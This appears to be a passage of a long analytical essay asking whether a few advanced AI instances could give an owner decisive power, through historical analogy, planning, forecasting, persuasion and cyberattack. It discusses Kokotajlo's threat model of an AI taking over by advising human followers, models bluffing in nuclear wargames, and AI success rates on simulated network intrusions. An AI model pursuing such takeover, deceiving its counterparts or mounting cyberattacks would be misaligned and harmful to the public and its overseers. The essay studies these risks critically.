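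Kokotajlo was answering people who think that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He argues that Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that they would have lacked the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for over a century, while their opponents had never dealt with anyone like them. An AI with a comparable advantage in cunning might therefore not need miraculous new weapons, and could win by advising human followers.

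According to the post, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, so the Spaniards were between 0.5% and 1.2% of the army. Kokotajlo counts this as evidence for diplomacy, since Cortés had to win those allies over, but it is also evidence that the result needed a very large number of people. Cortés also did not create the allies' hostility to the Aztecs, as the city of Tlaxcala was already considering rebellion when he took shelter there.

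Several readers replied that the Spaniards won mainly because smallpox and other infections from Europe killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, while the Spaniards had considerable immunity. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90%, the Spanish forces would still have been tiny by comparison, and that disease did not help Afonso at all. One reader, Matthew Barnett, objected that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos and disruption" for a while, but withdrew the limit after reading three history books. He and Barnett disagree about how quickly a state loses its ability to organise itself as its people die, so comparing army sizes cannot settle the disagreement.

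Afonso's case avoids the problem of disease, but it is weaker evidence that a few people can be decisive. Another reader pointed out that Portugal's ships gave it an advantage in an ocean where the monsoon winds made trade easy to predict. Afonso also took ports and sea routes but did not overthrow the great land empires of Asia.

The conquests of Mexico and Peru are still the best precedents for a small group gaining decisive power over a region. They required an advantage in weapons and experience, local people willing to fight their rulers, and probably an epidemic. Spain also sent reinforcements, and Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed to claim they represented a powerful king just to get a hearing.

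### Are small teams more original?

It is difficult to generalise from a handful of wars, but science offers millions of cases. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

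They measured disruption by looking at citations. If later papers cite a work and ignore the sources it built on, the work seems to have replaced those sources. If later papers cite them together, the work has probably extended them. The index is:

*D* = (*N*<sub>F</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / (*N*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>B</sub> + *N*<sub>R</sub>)

*N*<sub>F</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *N*<sub>B</sub> the number that cite both, and *N*<sub>R</sub> the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the work scores 0.4.

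An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), covers 50 million works. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for each paper's subject.

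Even these figures describe a modest advantage. If 5% of papers by teams of five were highly disruptive, for example, 8.6% of papers by solo authors would be. Recognition also comes slowly. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, say that small teams often need a decade or more before their contributions transform a field. A government could use its own discovery sooner if it recognised its importance.

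Other researchers dispute the finding. In 2024 Alexander Petersen and colleagues reported that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after controlling for the number of references and citations. Lin and colleagues reproduced that result, but found that it relied on citations from only the first five years after publication. When they applied the same model to papers with at least twenty years of citations, small teams were again more disruptive.

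Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, raise a more serious problem. Larger teams cite more references, and a paper with more references is more likely to share one with any later paper that cites it, which lowers its disruption score even if its ideas are just as new. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher over every period Huang and Xie tried, from two years to no limit, so using a longer period does not restore the original finding in their analysis.

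They also propose a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. Average disruption on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize winners. It ranks a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

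Scores on this test may partly reflect how often a work is cited. Suppose that a tenth of the papers that cite a work also cite one of its references, which has 200 citations in all. A work with 1,000 citations would score 0.73 against that reference, and a work with 10 citations would score 0.04, even though the share is the same. Papers by larger teams get more citations on average, which could explain some of their higher scores. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors causes disruption, and they studied only papers, so the results for patents and software still stand.

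Neither side's figures provide much evidence about a few AI instances. A team of ten counts as large in these studies, but the relevant comparison for a state is between ten instances and the thousands of experts it already employs.

### The small teams that failed

People remember small teams that succeeded. McRaven's thesis examined a selection of successful missions, according to Sandboxx's *Spec Ops*, and even Son Tay was a tactical success. Studying only successes cannot show whether a simple, well-rehearsed plan usually works, because the raids that failed may have had one too.

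The distortion can be very large. Suppose a thousand small teams each attempt something extraordinary, with a 1% chance of success. About ten succeed, and later generations read books about those ten. Someone who owns a few AI instances has only one team, with the same 1% chance.

The attempts to break Enigma before the war allow a fairer comparison, because more than one small team worked on the same machine. Dilly Knox, who had broken German codes in the First World War, led a British team that came close. Welchman says it failed because nobody on the team guessed that the Germans had simply wired the machine's keys to its wheels in alphabetical order, which looks obvious in retrospect. Rejewski did guess this. Knox was brilliant and had a state behind him, but for years he could not break the German military Enigma.

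Kokotajlo denies that he chose his conquests selectively. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and that the conquistadors had few failures. Two expeditions to Florida did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez landed there in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto arrived in 1539 with about 600 men, wandered for three years without finding an empire to conquer, and died of a fever. About half of his men eventually reached Mexico. Both expeditions had weapons similar to Pizarro's, and de Soto had seen how Pizarro won while fighting under him in Peru. But they found no emperor whose capture would paralyse a whole society and no great alliance of rebels to lead. A small group's success seems to have depended at least as much on its target as on its own abilities.

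James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study of team size, accepts that most attempts at discovery will fail. He recommends that funders act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely separate efforts, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. An owner with ten instances can run at most ten such efforts at a time, too few to follow his advice properly, while ten thousand instances would be enough. So even if small teams are more original, the best way to benefit from them may be to have many of them.

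### How far the comparison applies to AI

The strongest parallel between small elite teams and a few AI instances is concentrated talent. Turing could work on only one problem at a time, and Britain could not copy him. If an AI system were as good at codebreaking as Turing, its owner could run ten copies and put them all on the most important problem. But a human-level system might only match Turing's colleagues, most of whom thought in 1939 that naval Enigma was not worth attempting.

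The comparison is weaker for secrecy. Using AI instances would leave fewer people to betray a plan, but the number of people was not the most important factor in these cases. Thousands worked at Bletchley Park, yet the public did not learn about Ultra until the 1970s. Germany never realised that Britain was reading its messages, but the Soviet Union knew because John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley Park, was a Soviet agent. In his case and Fuchs's, one well-placed person was enough to betray the secret, and an engineer at the data centre might be enough too.

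AI instances might also help their owner surprise an enemy. The shaped charges at Eben-Emael worked partly because the Belgians had not prepared for them, and few states have prepared for an opponent with such AI. But a defender who survives the first attack can learn from it, so surprise is decisive only if the first success is large enough to prevent recovery.

The human teams depended heavily on their states. Britain paid a manufacturer to build Turing's bombes, and the prime minister intervened to find him typists. A government that owned a few instances could support them in the same way, but a small private group could not unless the instances first brought it money or followers. The historical cases are therefore most relevant to owners who are already powerful and would be adding a few brilliant contributors to a large organisation.

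Members of human teams also differed from one another in ways that copies of one model may not. Rejewski succeeded where Knox failed because he made a different guess, which ten copies of Knox might all have missed. An owner could reduce this risk by using models from several developers or by telling each instance to start from different assumptions. The first option is hardest for a group that has obtained only one advanced model, and the second works only if someone thinks of the right assumption to change.

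## Could a few instances win through planning, intelligence analysis or persuasion?

Planning gives a few instances their best chance of mattering as much as many would. A state has one grand strategy, which a small number of people decide and existing forces carry out. If an instance helped those people choose a better strategy, carrying it out would not require thousands of copies.

Germany's attack on France in 1940 shows how much a plan can achieve. The original plan put the main effort in Belgium, where the Allies expected it. Erich von Manstein, the chief of staff of an army group, argued for sending most of the tanks through the wooded hills of the Ardennes instead. The Allies had more tanks than Germany, but their best forces advanced into Belgium and the German tanks cut them off. France asked for an armistice within six weeks of the attack. But the plan didn't include a way to cross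 the English Channel, and Germany eventually lost the war.

Kremer's weak-link model also applies to a series of decisions. If a strategy needs five correct decisions and a government's leaders choose correctly 70% of the time, they get all five right 17% of the time. If advice raises their rate for each decision to 90%, that rises to 59%. A few instances could supply that advice, since five decisions do not require many advisers.

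### What better thinking cannot fix

*On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, gives the classic account of why military plans go wrong. Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the many small difficulties, such as bad weather, tired soldiers and late messages, that make simple things hard in war. An army consists of individuals, and any of them can cause a delay. A planner can allow for friction by keeping plans simple and holding forces in reserve, but cannot eliminate it by planning better.

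The five-decision example is much weaker once chance is included. If each correct decision has a 20% chance of failing for reasons nobody could foresee, the well-advised government succeeds 19% of the time instead of 59%. Even a government that always chose correctly would succeed only 33% of the time.

Planners also lack information, and they need judgement as well as facts. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which fills in missing facts, from judgement, which decides what matters and which risks are worth taking. They argue that as AI makes prediction less expensive, good data and human judgement become more valuable, because a decision needs all three. An instance might forecast the casualties of an invasion very accurately, but its owner would still have to decide whether the territory was worth that many lives.

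Opponents can make themselves impossible to predict. If a navy chooses one of ten convoy routes by drawing lots, an enemy that can watch only one route will find the convoy 10% of the time, however clever its planners are. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon lists decoys and randomisation among the ways a nuclear power could frustrate a disarming first strike. He adds that the attacker could never test such a complex plan under real conditions. Ordinary campaigns are easier to rehearse, but they give the opponent more time to adapt. An instance could revise a plan in minutes, but moving an army takes weeks and building a fleet takes years, and a rival can watch both.

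Finally, leaders have to follow the advice. Manstein's superiors moved him to another command, and his idea prevailed only after he explained it to Hitler, who had been thinking along similar lines. A leader who accepts an instance's advice only when it matches his own opinion gains nothing from it. He might reasonably want to see a track record before trusting the instance, but major strategic decisions are rare. An adviser who is right 70% of the time, no better than the leaders in the example, has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten decisions right. Ten decisions are therefore too few to show reliably that an adviser is exceptional.

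### Reading everything and judging a few things

Some intelligence work, such as collecting, translating and sorting material, grows with the volume of data. Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages a day and an instance takes six seconds to read one. Ten instances would read 144,000 messages a day, or about 14%. At Ord's illustrative price of $10,000 an hour for each instance, they would cost $2.4 million a day, or nearly $17 a message, so cheap models are better for this work.

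An agency could use cheap models to select the most interesting 1% of messages and pass those 10,000 to the ten expensive instances, which would then have 86 seconds for each. But the expensive instances would never see the messages that the cheap models discarded, so they could not recover any important ones discarded by mistake.

The US Defense Department has mostly presented its use of language models as a way to speed up routine work. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial models to about three million military and civilian staff. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, said they could use it to do research, format documents and analyse video and imagery at unprecedented speed. These claims are about giving AI to very many people, and are little evidence of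 whether it improves strategic decisions.

A few questions, such as what a rival intends to do, might be worth paying a great deal to answer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) bases the case for using AI on its ability to process more data than people can, and faster. It lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that call for human insight and empathy. That is a reason to doubt today's models, but an instance that reached human level at this task would by definition have that insight.

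The Cuban missile crisis shows both the value and the limits of such judgement. In September 1962, American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because this would go against its past practice. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected missiles on much the same evidence but could not persuade them. The dispute ended in October, when a spy plane photographed the missile sites. A few excellent AI instances might have sided with McCone a month earlier, but they would have had the same trouble convincing anyone, and the government would still have needed the aircraft to confirm that the missiles were there.

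### How well AI forecasts events

Forecasting contests are a good test of this kind of judgement, because each question eventually has a known answer. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup. In September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions looked no more than about four months ahead.

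Metaculus ran a more controlled comparison in early 2026, and the result was closer. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered, and the organisers combined each side's forecasts. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had trailed by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

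In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous test called ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The firm has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

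Metaculus also tested how the number of AI systems in a team affects forecasting accuracy. The best system alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten systems scored about two points below, and teams larger than ten did worse. The larger teams included weaker systems, so this does not show that more copies of the best one would be useless. It does suggest that a handful of good forecasters can provide most of the benefit, which is consistent with the view that a few instances could be enough.

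But AI forecasting systems are cheap. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the Metaculus Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Governments can buy similar services, and the start-up Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A few expensive instances would give a state an advantage only to the extent that they forecast better than the cheap systems its rivals could buy. Nobody knows how much better forecasts can get, and some events may be as unpredictable as the weather a month from now.

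### From forecasts to plans

A planner needs conditional forecasts, which differ from the ones in these contests. Knowing what a rival would do if the state blockaded a port is more useful than knowing how likely war is in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but still trailed the best humans.

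Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If a government blockaded ports only when war already looked likely, war would often follow blockades even if they did nothing to cause it. To choose between policies, the planner has to separate the effect of the blockade from the circumstances that led to it. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy computer game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens, which a government cannot do with a real war.

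Forecasting contests also provide little evidence about forecasts over years or decades, the timescale of grand strategy. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. A state that used its instances to plan a race for technological leadership would therefore be relying on them in the area where forecasters' records are worst.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the companies whose systems did well in the contests. He thinks AI's main advantage is speed, since a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also thinks figuring out how to use forecasts in decisions may be harder than producing accurate ones.

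### Language models in wargames

Wargames come closer to strategy because the other side reacts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, every model publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The two sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

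The models' success depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games against other models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. The samples are tiny, with only three games between these two models in each condition, but a reversal this sharp should worry a government that had tested its AI strategist in only one kind of crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to make concessions or withdraw, which would be dangerous for the model's owner in a real nuclear crisis.

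These models played one another, so their victories do not show that they could beat a competent human staff. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with MBA students who had taken part in simulated crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, and in a simulated wildfire in the United States. Given the same briefings and choices, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time.

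The students were not expert strategists and nobody scored the quality of the decisions, so low agreement does not show that the models chose badly. In their explanations, which are more informative, the models stressed stability and cooperation and reasoned little about how to defeat an adversary, although every model chose more severe actions in the second round. If the explanations reflect how the models reach decisions, the models are poorly suited to an owner who wants to dominate its rivals.

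*WGSR-Bench* (2025), an older test, measured performance directly by having a language-model agent play a military simulation against two demonstration opponents. The agent's average win rate ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the scenario. In one scenario it lost every game against one opponent and won every game against the other. Newer models would probably do better, but none of these studies provides evidence that an AI strategist is reliably better than good human ones.

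### Persuading the public

AI has beaten human experts most clearly at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

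The AI systems' advantage came from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true. An expensive instance that ran at human speed might therefore lack the advantage that ordinary commercial models have.

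Persuading a whole population takes many instances. If ten instances each held one 14-minute conversation at a time, they would talk to about 375,000 people in a year, less than 1% of an electorate of 50 million. They could reach more people by switching between conversations while people typed. However, the effects of persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. To keep opinions from drifting back, an owner might have to repeat the conversations, which would take more instances.

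### Persuading a few powerful people

A few instances would be enough to work on a few leaders, but leaders may be harder to persuade than the participants were. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Even if these rates applied to government ministers, and to each one independently, AI would win over all three ministers in a group of three opponents only 11% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% for the humans. If a plan needed any one of the three, AI would succeed 86% of the time and the humans 56% to 71%.

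There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to leaders. The participants were volunteers whom the researchers paid to read and reply to strangers, on questions in which they had little at stake. A minister can stop reading, and has advisers who can check claims and argue the other side. AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so knowledge alone may not protect leaders very well. Their existing relationships might protect them, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test AI against persuaders whom the audience already knew and trusted.

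A few people have misled a powerful enemy before. By 1944 Juan Pujol García, a Spanish double agent codenamed Garbo, and his British handler had invented a network of 27 informants, whose reports they sent to German intelligence. The reports helped persuade the German high command that the Normandy landings were a diversion, which led it to keep strong forces near Calais to meet a larger invasion that never came. An AI instance could write convincingly as 27 different people. But the deception mattered so much because a real army was landing in Normandy. It also relied on the trust Garbo had spent years gaining, dummy equipment, false radio traffic and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who could see whether the Germans believed it.

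### Which tasks could be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance that an AI breakthrough might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways but could not remove their nuclear deterrent, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could do as it liked with them. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage.

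Sorting intelligence and forecasting events probably wouldn't give a state a decisive advantage. They help it see what is happening, but it still needs the means to act, and rivals can buy much of the same help cheaply. Persuasion could win an election or an ally, which would be a valuable but not decisive advantage over other states. It might matter more to a group trying to seize power inside a state, where winning over a few officers could be enough.

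Of these tasks, only planning could plausibly decide a contest between great powers by itself, and only if the owner's forces were already nearly strong enough to win. Manstein's plan worked because Germany had an army that could beat France if used well. No campaign plan removes a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. To give their owner a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a few instances would have to provide a new capability as well as a better plan for using existing ones.

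## Could a few instances win through cyber operations?

A few instances could develop a new way of breaking into computers without factories or soldiers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as an ability to find and exploit flaws in an enemy's cyber defences so good that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy for an attack that destroys an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

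Mitre, who works at the research organisation RAND, means a strike that completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. Even a perfect strike would leave the enemy with its missiles, aircraft and soldiers. He also asked the senators to imagine an AI company that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. That would be mass deployment, but a few instances might still develop the weapon if finding the right flaws depends more on skill than on labour.

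### One flaw, many systems

Software companies sell the same product to millions of customers, so a flaw in the product is on every customer's machine. Attackers prize zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a flaw to do something the machine's owner hasn't allowed. A specialist might need months to find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but copying the exploit takes almost no effort. Attackers can reuse it without a large staff because the victims have already installed the flawed software.

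EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, shows how widely attackers can exploit a single flaw. The US National Security Agency developed it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within three months, other attackers had built it into WannaCry and NotPetya, programs that spread between machines by themselves. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, also hit companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

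Getting into a network is only the start of most cyber operations. What attackers can do next depends on how the network works, which varies from one to another. To keep their access, they have to evade the defenders looking for them. The more they use an exploit, the more likely someone is to notice it and fix the flaw. Effects on physical equipment are even harder to predict, since a power company, for example, may be able to switch to manual control.

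A splendid strike is also much harder than an ordinary intrusion, because the attacker has to disable everything the enemy could retaliate with, while a thief who wants any company's data needs only one success. Suppose the enemy could respond from 50 separate networks, and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each. If the results are independent, the attacker has only an 8% chance of disabling all 50. At 99% per network, that chance rises to 61%, and reaching 95% overall requires 99.9% per network.

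A flaw common to all 50 networks would change this calculation, because the same exploit would work on all of them or on none. A few instances are therefore most dangerous to an enemy that runs the same software everywhere. That enemy could protect itself by running different software on a few networks or disconnecting them from the internet.

### The best, the fastest and the cheapest model

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and considers how better AI would affect each. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer. He also argues that the most intelligent model will not always win. A less intelligent but faster model may win a race, and a cheaper one may win if the number of attacks decides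 the result. If a task is simple enough, a better model may not help.

An owner with a few expensive instances therefore has an advantage mainly in contests that depend on quality, such as finding a new flaw in software that experts have already examined. A fast model might do better at exploiting a publicly announced flaw before defenders install the fix, and cheap models are better for sending millions of fraudulent emails.

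If the most capable systems are expensive to train and run, Lohn thinks they might stay with a few well-funded organisations. Governments might also keep a lead in offensive cyber operations without the best general-purpose model, because they have classified tools and data. Both would favour actors that are already powerful. But he expects superiority to be fleeting, since the country or company with the best AI may be only a few innovations away from losing its lead.

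Lohn imagines a defending AI that finds and blocks a million possible methods of attack, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from the same large pool, the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one method that works, even if the defender has blocked 99.9% of the pool. But if the defender finds everything the attacker does, the attacker has no method that works. This is the best argument for quality over quantity in cyber operations, because the attacker might gain nothing by running more copies of the weaker AI.

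Repeated attempts also raise the risk of exposure, so an attacker that needs secrecy would prefer a few strong attempts to many weak ones. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, and when one defender discovers a new technique, the others can quickly learn to block it. Suppose each attempt by a weak instance has a 5% chance of success and a 2% chance of exposing the whole operation. Forty-five attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, but a 60% chance of exposure. If a stronger instance succeeds half the time with the same risk per attempt, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success and only an 8% chance of exposure.

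Other asymmetries are worse for an owner of expensive instances. Defenders can run large models on their own computers and freely give them data. An attacker has to run a small model on the victim's machines or send data to a distant server, and either might alert the defenders. An instance that needs a hundred times the usual computing power is especially hard to hide. It is more useful for preparation on the attacker's own computers, such as looking for flaws in software that the attacker can copy.

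Attackers may also need many devices in different places, because defenders can easily spot and block a stream of attacks from one machine. But Lohn notes that many very damaging attacks have required no more than a laptop. He also warns that a single slow step, such as setting up servers and false identities, can keep a whole campaign slow.

### When both sides search for flaws

The same AI that helps an attacker find flaws can help a defender find and fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens as both sides invest more. They assume that a system has a fixed number of flaws, that the two sides find them independently, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is:

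*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

Here *N* is the total number of flaws, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's effort. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows the results for a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
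|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. Beyond a certain point, more effort helps the defender, who has by then found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in the defender's line until the defending army is large enough to fill them.

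The result changes if only one side has the new capability. Suppose both sides start with an effort of two, and AI raises its user's effort to eight. The attacker can expect 6.4 zero-days if only it has the AI, and 0.4 if only the defender does. The owner of a few exceptional instances could therefore gain a great deal while nobody else had similar AI, but could lose most of that gain once defenders had it too.

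Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which would be likely if both used the same or similar AI models. But their simple model treats all flaws as equally easy to find, so it leaves out the main worry about a few superhuman instances, that they would find flaws defenders could not find however much they spent. Lohn suggests this worry has a limit, because some software has been mathematically proven secure and even a superhuman attacker could not break it directly. The attacker would have to find a false assumption behind the proof, such as that the hardware is reliable.

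The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. EternalBlue shows that this is too optimistic. According to Lohn, installing an update often takes much longer than writing it, because updates can interrupt a service or break other software. He thinks AI could help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them faster. AI may also help people produce more software, and so more flaws, which would undermine the model's assumption that the number of flaws is fixed.

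### Simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

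AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview soon afterwards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

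Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Mythos Preview's list prices, depending on the split between input and output and before any discount for repeated input. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would need about 3.3 attempts per success, which would cost between $8,000 and $42,000 if every attempt used all its tokens. At a 60% success rate, three independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. A few instances would therefore be enough to take over one network like this, at a price a criminal gang could afford.

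Attacking many networks at once, however, as in a surprise attack on a whole country, takes many instances unless the networks share a flaw or the attacker uses a program that spreads by itself. Suppose an attempt on one network took ten hours and succeeded 60% of the time. Ten instances would need about ten weeks to break into a thousand networks, giving the first victims plenty of time to warn the rest. A thousand instances would break into about 600 of them in the first ten hours.

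AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making more progress with larger budgets up to the 100-million-token limit, and that recent models gain the most from extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with the same limit, in which the software condensed the record of earlier work so that a model could continue for longer. These results support the idea that an owner could get more by concentrating computing power on a few attempts, but they do not show where the gains would stop.

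These tests also provide little evidence of a lasting advantage, because a second developer had matched the first version of Mythos Preview by the time AISI published its May results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that version each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both averaged about 22 steps.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models succeeded at almost all of them.

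The simulated networks were much easier targets than a well-run government network because they had no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A splendid strike would have to disable a rival's military and intelligence networks, which are among the systems a state has most reason to defend.

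### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, tested the model on software that people use. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

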